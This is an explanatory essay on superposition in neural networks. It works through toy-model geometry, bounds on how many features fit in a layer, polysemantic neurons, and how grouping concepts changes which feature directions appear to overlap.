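# Superposition in neural networks and whether features look entangled only at some scales of analysis

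## Neurons, features and what "scale of analysis" means

An artificial neural network is a program that multiplies and adds numbers, most of which are learned in training. People choose the architecture and the data, but nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to distinguish a cat from a car. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by studying the network's parts. The obvious part to study is the single neuron, but many neurons respond to several things with no evident connection. For some years the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. A further question is how much of the entanglement is in the network itself and how much comes from the size of the pieces researchers divide it into.

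### Activations and directions

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron produces one number for a given input, its activation. The activations of a layer, written in order, form a vector, so a layer of 4,096 neurons turns an image into a list of 4,096 numbers. Activation space is the space of all such lists, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space represents a fixed weighting of the neurons, and a single neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

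The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction. To compute it, we multiply the vector and the direction entry by entry and add the results. For a layer of two neurons with activations (2, 1), the dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers call this number a readout.

Most of the networks in the current debate are transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each token separately, and their hidden units are the "neurons" of a language model. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from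 the Inside*, set it out, an MLP takes the residual vector h and adds to it

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

To get a neuron's activation, the model takes the dot product of h with that neuron's row of W₁, adds a constant from b₁, and applies the function σ (for instance a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). It then multiplies the neuron's column of W₂, a fixed vector, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a vector that is switched on more or less strongly depending on the context. Many recent models multiply two dot products to get the activation, which complicates how a neuron reads from the stream but doesn't change how it writes to it.

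The neuron axes matter inside an MLP because σ acts on each neuron separately. Interpretability researchers say that such a space has a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't have one, because you could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to match, and the network would compute the same thing. So a single MLP neuron may correspond to something meaningful, but there is no particular reason to expect that of a single residual stream coordinate.

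### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French", though usage varies. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, while Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept. The vector that represents a feature is called the feature direction, which helps keep it distinct from the property itself.

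The linear representation hypothesis connects the two. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d,

where x is the input, h(x) the activation vector, w_j the direction of feature j, and ρ_j(x) the strength with which x has that property. In words, every feature that is present adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, and the activation vector is roughly the total.

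Suppose the two-neuron layer represents "dog" with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "car" with the direction (0.8, −0.6). A picture with dog at strength 2 and car at strength 1 gives the activations (2, 1). The dog readout is 2, as computed above, and the car readout is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Both readouts are exact because the two directions are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero. The individual neurons are harder to interpret because each responds to both dogs and cars. An activation of 2 in the first neuron, for example, could also come from a car at strength 2.5 with no dog. Shi and colleagues make the same point by rotating two perpendicular features 45° away from the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both features, but the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Mixed neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

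Overlapping directions, by contrast, cause interference, which is a false signal in one feature's readout produced by another feature. If the car direction were moved to (1, 0), its dot product with the dog direction would be 0.6, so a car alone at strength 1 would produce a dog readout of 0.6. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must interfere with at least one of the others.

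Researchers have not settled how much of a real network fits the formula. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which says that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, which says that only some concepts have a direction. The weak version has decent support. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can read many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. Features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several subspaces are evidence against the strong version. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, which seems right. Any count of "the features in this layer" therefore assumes more than the evidence for the weak version supports.

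### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers reported mixed neurons before there was a word for them. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each hidden neuron, they collected the 1,000 images that activated it most, sorted them into clusters, and used each cluster to generate a synthetic image that would strongly activate the neuron. One neuron in a late layer seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles and divers but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clusters may have been impure, in which case using more of them would have separated the turtles from the divers, or the neuron may have responded to a mixture that was useful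 for classifying many kinds of image. They tried two other visualization methods, but the results were inconclusive.

A well-known example of a neuron that responds to several different things comes from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) generates images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen neuron fires strongly, with an added term that encourages the images to differ from one another. For unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs as its triggers and called neurons of this kind polysemantic.

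They also denied that the neuron was responding to some subtle similarity between cats and cars, since the generated images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This case is harder than the turtle neuron, where one ordinary word covers everything. However, such images show what activates a neuron most strongly, and show little about its weaker responses or what later layers do with its output. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the InceptionV1 evidence.

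Researchers hoped to read a network's algorithms off the weights between neurons. The weight between a wheel detector and a car detector, for example, would show how strongly one feeds the other. Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that when two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, though the most natural unit of computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers also had other reasons to move away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who think that move deserves a second look, recall in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that representations appeared to change from layer to layer and that recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons.

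Rejecting the neuron as the unit of analysis did not by itself give researchers a better one. *Feature Visualization* reported from experience that random directions in activation space are often interpretable too, though less often than neurons. Researchers needed a way to search for good directions, and most turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

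### What "scale" can mean

Barez and colleagues formally define a neuron as polysemantic if it has large activations on some inputs for each of two distinct concepts, and if changing those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Whoever applies the definition must decide what counts as "distinct" and "large", and a stricter or looser reading of either word can change whether the same neuron is classed as polysemantic.

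Those are two of at least six settings that determine the scale of an analysis, meaning how fine-grained the description is. A researcher can change one without changing the others.

The first sense of "scale of analysis" is the unit being studied, which can be a neuron, a direction, or a subspace (the flat region that several directions span). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder can split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into parts that are closer to having one meaning each.

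A researcher who uses the entries of a learned dictionary (latents) as the unit of analysis must also choose how many entries the dictionary has. This number, the dictionary width, is usually a whole-number multiple of the dimension of the activations. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a wide one has separate latents for terriers and hounds.

The sparsity level is the number of latents that may be active on one input. Some autoencoders set it directly by keeping only the k largest activations, and others use a penalty that discourages activity. If only one latent may be active, a dictionary needs a latent for red cars to represent a red car, but if two may be active, it can combine "red" and "car".

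A neuron's apparent subject depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, so its subject seems much vaguer with a low cutoff than with a high one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one Qwen model exert most of their downstream influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. This is a reason to set the cutoff high, since a description of only those firings covers most of the neuron's effect on the output, though it leaves out most of the times the neuron is active.

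The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how broadly "one concept" is defined. The AlexNet neuron has one meaning if "something underwater" counts as a concept, but several if turtles and divers must be kept apart. Tigges and colleagues grant that a neuron's label can depend on this choice, and they prefer to classify neurons by the computations they take part in. This approach is more testable because researchers can intervene on a computation, but they still have to decide when two computations are the same. Human vocabulary cannot serve as the standard either, because a network may consistently reuse concepts for which people have no word, as Barez and colleagues allow.

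Changing the size of a network changes the network itself, whereas the other five settings change only how someone describes a fixed network. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that a single car neuron in a small network gives way to many neurons for specific cars in a larger one. This resembles the split into terriers and hounds in a wider dictionary. Two measures of sparsity can also move in opposite directions as a network grows. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold, so the largest model is sparser only when measured by share.

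### Three claims about scale

"Features look entangled only at some scales" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the description changes with scale, so the same network can show mixed neurons at one setting and clean directions at another. Few people would dispute this, and the two-neuron layer with dogs and cars is already an example. It is less clear how much descriptions of real networks change, and whether the fine descriptions relate to the coarse ones in any orderly way.

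A second claim is that what can be read back changes with scale. Reading a feature back means recovering its strength from the activations to within a stated error. In the two-neuron layer, the first neuron alone does not determine the strength of "dog", but the two neurons together determine it exactly. What can be read back also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two features share a single dimension. When both features are rare, a decoder with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder for the same activations never explains more than half of the variance of either one. So a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

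A much stronger claim is that no scale is privileged, meaning that no level of description picks out the network's real parts. Olah and colleagues took the opposite view when they proposed, as a deliberately speculative thesis, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They compared their programme to the microscope, which let biologists discover cells. On their view, there is a correct level of detail, and coarser descriptions miss real distinctions. On the rival view, the entries in a dictionary of features keep splitting as researchers enlarge it, and nothing in the network determines where to stop.

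The milder claims do not decide between these pictures. Tissue looks different at every magnification, but it is still made of cells. Better evidence for a privileged scale would be that independent analyses kept finding the same units, or that interventions on those units predicted behaviour better than interventions on anything coarser or finer. In an MLP, there is some reason to treat neurons as the basic units, because σ acts on each one separately, but there is no similar reason to favour any unit in the residual stream. Accurate readout is also not enough to establish a privileged scale. Shi and colleagues separate recovering a feature's value from identifying its direction, because a decoder can return the right values even when the data do not determine which dictionary of directions produced them.

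## How a network can hold more features than dimensions

A layer with more features to store than dimensions must either drop some features or store some of them in overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied which of these training produces. Nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model, so they built small networks in which they could choose the features and read each feature's direction from the weights.

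### The toy model

The input is a vector x with n entries, one for the strength of each feature. Entry x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In the basic version the features switch on independently of one another. The network compresses the n strengths into a smaller number m of hidden activations,

h = Wx,

and then tries to rebuild the input from them:

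x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i, so h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction in turn. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is therefore

|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i.

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from all the other active features, and the bias b_i is a learned constant. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

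L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. An extra feature lowers the loss because the network can now rebuild it, but it also raises the loss by leaking into the readouts of the others.

Without the ReLU, letting features overlap never lowers the error. The linear version of the model keeps the m most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. A calculation by Shi and colleagues helps explain this, using five uncorrelated features with one unit of variance each and a hidden layer of two dimensions. A linear readout of two numbers can recover at most two units of variance, so at least three remain unexplained, whether the network spreads all five directions around the plane or drops three features. If each feature also has to be read along its own direction, as in the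 toy model, spreading them evenly gives a total squared error of 7.5, compared with 5 for guessing the average every time.

With the ReLU, the number of features a network stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network behaved like the linear one, storing five features in perpendicular directions and dropping the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared at higher sparsity.

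Sparsity changes which inputs dominate the loss. The average loss is a weighted sum of the losses on inputs with no active feature, one active feature, two, and so on. As S approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on inputs with at most one active feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss, because the ReLU turns a negative readout into zero, the correct answer. Two features in opposite directions produce only negative interference (as long as strengths are positive), so they can share a dimension with little loss.

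### An abrupt switch

The change from dropping a feature to overlapping it with another is abrupt. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each of which is on at strength 1 with probability p and otherwise off. If the network stores one and always outputs 0 for the other, the expected squared error is p. If it gives them the directions +1 and −1, the hidden activation is x₁ − x₂, and the ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for both. The expected error is then 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is between 0 and ½.

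At that crossing point, the best arrangement changes abruptly and the slope of the lowest achievable loss drops from 2 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a term from physics, and found it both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks. The exact boundary depends on details such as what the network outputs for the dropped feature. If it outputs the feature's average instead of 0, the crossing falls to p = ⅓. In a comment on the paper, Tom McGrath reported a further regime in the version without a bias. When both features are important and often active, they can end up with nearly the same direction, and the network confuses them.

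Larger models show more variety. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores ½. The measured values clustered at ½ and at a few other fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. These shapes tend to lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere within a shape but not between shapes.

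Real networks probably do not contain such tidy polygons, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same fraction under the name "capacity", and the fractions add up to at most m. In its model, which has a quadratic output instead of a ReLU, features tend to share one large block rather than many small polygons. Sharing helps in that model only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Sparse features often meet that condition, so sharing dimensions can help rare features in both models.

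### The pentagon in numbers

For example, when a network represents five equally important features in two dimensions and each is active 5 percent of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.309, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.809.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its readout is 1. It also leaks 0.309 into features 2 and 5, and −0.809 into features 3 and 4. The ReLU removes the negative leaks. A bias of −0.309 on every output brings the positive leaks down to zero, but it also reduces feature 1's readout from 1 to 0.691. The squared error still falls from 0.191 to 0.095.

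Longer directions can undo the shrinkage. If every direction has length 1.203 and the bias is −0.447, a single feature at strength 1 comes back as exactly 1, with no leaks. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained pentagons were off the unit circle for this reason. Weaker activations still shrink, because the bias subtracts the same amount whatever the strength. A feature at strength 0.5 comes back as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 disappears.

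When two features are active at once, how accurately the network recovers them depends on which two they are. The table uses feature directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309.

| Active at strength 1 | Raw readouts of features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
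| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, each strengthens the other's signal, and the decoder recovers both exactly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which is inactive. A better decoder wouldn't fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The hidden activations are the same as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.618.

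The pentagon survives because its features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 5 percent of the time, 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one and only about 2 percent have more. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature progressively rarer, the other four moved towards it, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

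Real features don't switch on independently, though, and the table suggests that a network could exploit this by placing features that often occur together next to each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. They trained the toy autoencoder on inputs that each recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs).

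With 200 hidden dimensions, words of similar meaning clustered together. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, and seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with, so interference from "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Weight decay favours this solution because relying on correlations can work with much smaller weights than filtering out interference, which takes one nearly full-length direction per feature. The toy model produces polygons of mutually repelling features when the features are independent, so these polygons are a poor guide to how a language model arranges related concepts.

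### Overlap and recovery

Overlapping directions are not enough for superposition, since a network could overlap its features so badly that nothing can recover them. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues that has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition, to within a tolerance ε, if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
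2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε.

Here R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

The second condition depends on which decoders count. In the example of two opposite features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is on. This is 0.947 for p = 0.05 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. A linear decoder can only rescale and shift the hidden activation x₁ − x₂. Each feature contributes half the variance of that activation, so the best linear estimate of either feature has an R² of ½, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough, and non-linear when only some other decoder is.

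Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. For the two rare features, it is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if only linear decoders are allowed and the tolerance is below ½. The network is the same in both cases, so the number of features a layer holds is undefined until someone specifies the allowed decoders and the tolerance.

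The choice of readout direction matters even among linear decoders. With dog at (0.6, 0.8) and car at (1, 0), reading dog along its own direction gives a false dog readout when only a car is present. Reading dog along (0, 1.25) instead gives exactly 1 for a dog and 0 for a car.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activations, from its probe vector, which is used to recover the feature. Accurate readout requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but those representation vectors can be almost parallel to one another. They construct such a case, although it needs long vectors. If both kinds of vector have length at most 1, accurate readout requires different features to have nearly perpendicular directions. A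 network therefore does not necessarily confuse two features whose directions are similar.

### How many dimensions are enough

Suppose that a layer has to store n features, of which at most k are active on any one input. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions it needs if one fixed linear map must return every feature's value to within ε, on every possible input of this kind with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order

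k² log n

is enough, and that no arrangement can manage with less than order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width. The expensive quantity is k, the number active at once. If it doubles, the required width roughly quadruples.

The factor of k² comes from the worst case, in which all k active features leak into the same readout with the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each leak must be below ε/k. With randomly chosen directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap among n features is around √(log n / m). Setting that equal to ε/k gives a width m of about k² log n / ε².

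A decoder that does more work needs less room. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, offers one called ℓ₁ minimisation. It considers every set of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable arrangement of directions, this recovers every k-sparse input exactly from a width of order

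k log(n/k).

Doubling k now only roughly doubles the width. This is because the decoder computes which features are active for each input, whereas the linear map applies the same weights every time.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear probe doesn't substantially lower the width needed in the worst case. This is compatible with the two-feature example, where the ReLU was crucial, because the two results measure different things. The proof concerns on/off features and whether a probe can tell, on every allowed input, if a feature is present. A ReLU cannot help with that because it never reverses the order of two readouts, so a plain threshold would work just as well. In the two-feature example, the ReLU improved the estimated *values* by removing negative leaks, and the score was an average that gave little weight to the input with both features on, where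 the estimates were very poor.

Linear readout also needs less width when one arrangement of directions doesn't have to work for every combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any fixed set of k active features and randomly drawn directions, a width of order k log n is enough for linear readout to succeed with high probability. Random leaks differ in sign and largely cancel, so their total grows like √k rather than k.

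The difference is large at realistic sizes. For a million features with ten active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions without noise, while the random construction of Garg and colleagues gives about 26,000 for the worst-case guarantee. Both widths are sufficient but not necessary. Still, a layer with 4,096 dimensions meets Vompa's standard and may well fail the worst-case one. The assumption of random directions also fails in trained networks, as the clusters of related words show.

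Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, found a similar gap for the toy model's decoder. They asked when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) switches on exactly the right outputs for on/off features. The decoder works for up to about m/log n active features if they are active at random and the directions are well spread, but only up to about √m if it has to work for every combination of active features.

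One example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping by +1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an absent feature's readout is at most 3/7 and a present one's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between those values always works. With four active, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. But they also show a set of six active features that the same decoder recovers correctly.

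These results are relevant to the claim that what can be read back changes with scale. A standard sparse autoencoder finds its active latents with a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle decode iteratively, so they could use features packed too tightly for such an autoencoder to read. This argument doesn't show that any trained model works this way.

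All of these bounds share a trade-off that *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes as a competition between superposition and composition. Four on/off neurons can label sixteen coloured shapes if only one shape is present at a time. Such a code has no general way to show a red circle and a blue square together, and a linear probe usually cannot pick out a single colour from it. Features that must combine freely need about one dimension each, so packing in more features relies on some combinations rarely or never occurring. The bounds also cover only storage, and a network needs more room to compute with packed features.

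### Mixed neurons without packing

Polysemanticity is a property observed in single neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. In the earlier example, the neurons responded to both dogs and cars even though the two feature directions were perpendicular. That example doesn't meet the first condition in the definition of superposition, and rotating the directions onto the neuron axes would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for every feature in a layer with more features than dimensions.

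*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and funders for often treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. It cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. Most neurons therefore resist a short description, but the same result would occur if features lay along directions that didn't match individual neurons, even with no more features than dimensions. The essay also mentions nonlinear representations, which no list of directions would describe. It offers no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity people observe.

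Mixed neurons can also arise by accident in training. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. Training adds a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, which pushes each feature to concentrate on a single neuron. This is usually the neuron that happened to respond most strongly to the feature under the random initial weights, and sometimes two features end up on the same neuron.

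If the two features use the neuron with the same sign, they interfere, and training forces at least one off the neuron. If they use it with opposite signs, the output ReLU separates them, so nothing in training pushes them apart. Any two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and about half of these collisions have opposite signs. A network with 100 features and 1,000 neurons would therefore have about five collisions and two or three permanently mixed neurons. The report's experiments matched the predicted trend. Making such collisions rare would require roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

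A reader of the report objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron carried no penalty. The reader predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features do rarely occur together, but agreed that this needed testing. A later workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, also argues that features can share neurons even when there is ample room. It is unknown how much of the mixing in large models starts this way.

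Accidental sharing also exposes a limit of the formal definition, which a network can meet without being short of dimensions. Two features with opposite directions on one neuron overlap, and a ReLU decoder recovers both, so they count as being in superposition even if hundreds of neurons are idle. To show that a network is short of dimensions, researchers must also show that it has more recoverable features than dimensions. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If the mixing was an accident, each copy might take over one of the features.

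## How grouping concepts changes which directions overlap

To show that a layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, researchers first have to specify the features. This is easy in a toy model because they chose the features themselves. In a trained network, as Shi and colleagues point out, the definition of superposition applies only after someone has guessed which properties of the input the network represents and estimated a direction for each. Two researchers with different lists of properties can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same activations show superposition.

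### Four objects in three dimensions

Suppose that a layer of three neurons represents four kinds of object with these directions:

- dog = (1, 0, 0.5)
- cat = (1, 0, −0.5)
- car = (0, 1, 0.5)
- truck = (0, 1, −0.5)

A picture with several objects produces the sum of their directions. Activations can be negative here, as they can in the residual stream.

A researcher who cares only about animals and vehicles might average the directions for dog and cat, and those for car and truck. This gives "animal" = (1, 0, 0) and "vehicle" = (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. With only these two features in three dimensions, there is no superposition.

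Treating the four objects as separate features puts four features in three dimensions, so some must overlap. The cosine of two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.6 for dog and cat and 0.2 for dog and car. The third neuron is positive for both dogs and cars, so it looks polysemantic, although the network is the same in both analyses.

Averaging does not always remove overlap, however. There are three ways to sort the four objects into pairs:

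| Groups | Average directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cat; car and truck | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| dog and car; cat and truck | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.33 |
| dog and truck; cat and car | (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

Only the first grouping gives perpendicular directions, and the last makes the two groups identical. With some other arrangements of directions, no grouping helps. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total overlap of a set of directions, and four directions in three dimensions reach it when they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/3. However you sort these four into two pairs, the pairs' averages point in opposite directions, so the coarse features overlap more than the fine ones. Averaging therefore reveals a clean split between animals and vehicles only because these particular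 activations already contain it.

A third list removes the overlap without giving up the detail. Suppose the third axis stands for some property that dogs share with cars but not with cats or trucks. The layer then has three perpendicular features, and a dog is an animal with that property. The four vectors alone don't tell us whether this is a better description. It would help to know if the same property turns up in other objects and if later layers use it. (Some researchers think that every network has one correct finest list, which would settle the matter.)

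### What each list can read back

A dog with a truck and a cat with a car both give the activations (1, 1, 0), so no decoder can tell these two pictures apart using the fine list. A decoder can still use the coarse list to identify one animal and one vehicle, because the first coordinate is the number of animals and the second is the number of vehicles in any mixture of the four objects.

The collision happens because dog minus cat equals car minus truck. The layer provides only three numbers for four unknown strengths. The toy model's pentagon had a similar collision, in which two active features looked like a third.

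If every picture contains just one object, the fine question has an answer too. With h₁ and h₃ for the first and third activations, the readout

ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 0.5)

gives 1 for a dog and 0 for the other three objects. Similar formulas work for cats, cars and trucks. When a dog and a truck appear together, all four readouts give 0.5.

A purely linear readout cannot isolate dogs even in pictures of one object. Since dog + truck = cat + car, its outputs for a dog and a truck must add up to the same total as its outputs for a cat and a car, but a perfect dog readout would give totals of 1 and 0. If the four objects are equally common, the best linear readout explains two thirds of the variance of "dog". If every picture instead contains one animal and one vehicle, chosen independently, half of the pictures show either a dog with a truck or a cat with a car. Both pairs give (1, 1, 0), so no decoder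 can tell them apart or explain more than half of the variance. How well "dog" can be decoded therefore depends on which objects appear together, as well as on the directions and the decoder.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines a measure of overlap that depends on the data as well as the directions. This "effective interference" is the product of three numbers: the overlap of two features' directions, how often both features are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. If two features never occur together, their effective interference is zero, however similar their directions are.

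For example, suppose dogs appear with cars in 10 percent of pictures and with cats in 1 percent, always at strength 1. The dot products are 0.25 for dog and car and 0.75 for dog and cat, so the effective interference is 0.025 for the first pair and 0.0075 for the second. The dog and car features interfere more, even though their directions overlap less. In sparse autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that the more constrained designs selectively reduced overlap among latents that fire together.

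The measure uses the strengths that the autoencoder has already assigned, so it cannot detect some errors, such as the autoencoder representing a cat and a car as a dog and a truck. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the measure's sign doesn't show whether the interaction helps or harms the reconstruction.

### Two causes of overlap

The directions for dog and cat overlap because dogs and cats are both animals, while those for dog and car overlap because the layer uses its third axis to separate both dogs from cats and cars from trucks.

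Adding a fourth neuron can remove the overlap between animals and vehicles, but not the overlap within each group. Suppose the animals keep the third axis and the vehicles use the fourth, so that car = (0, 1, 0, 0.5) and truck = (0, 1, 0, −0.5). Dog and car are now perpendicular, and a linear readout recovers all four objects in any combination. The cosine of dog and cat is still 0.6, because that overlap wasn't caused by having too few neurons. The formal definition of superposition doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of overlap. It requires only that recoverable features have overlapping directions, so these four objects still count as being in superposition.

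In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, which is overlap between unrelated concepts, from structural interference, which is overlap that reflects a real relationship. They regard incidental interference as a compression trick that researchers would like to undo. Undoing structural interference would lose information about how the concepts are related.

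One illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The directions overlap within each group but not between groups. The directions in each group average to zero, so replacing each group with its average would erase both. A coarse description has to keep the plane and the axis instead.

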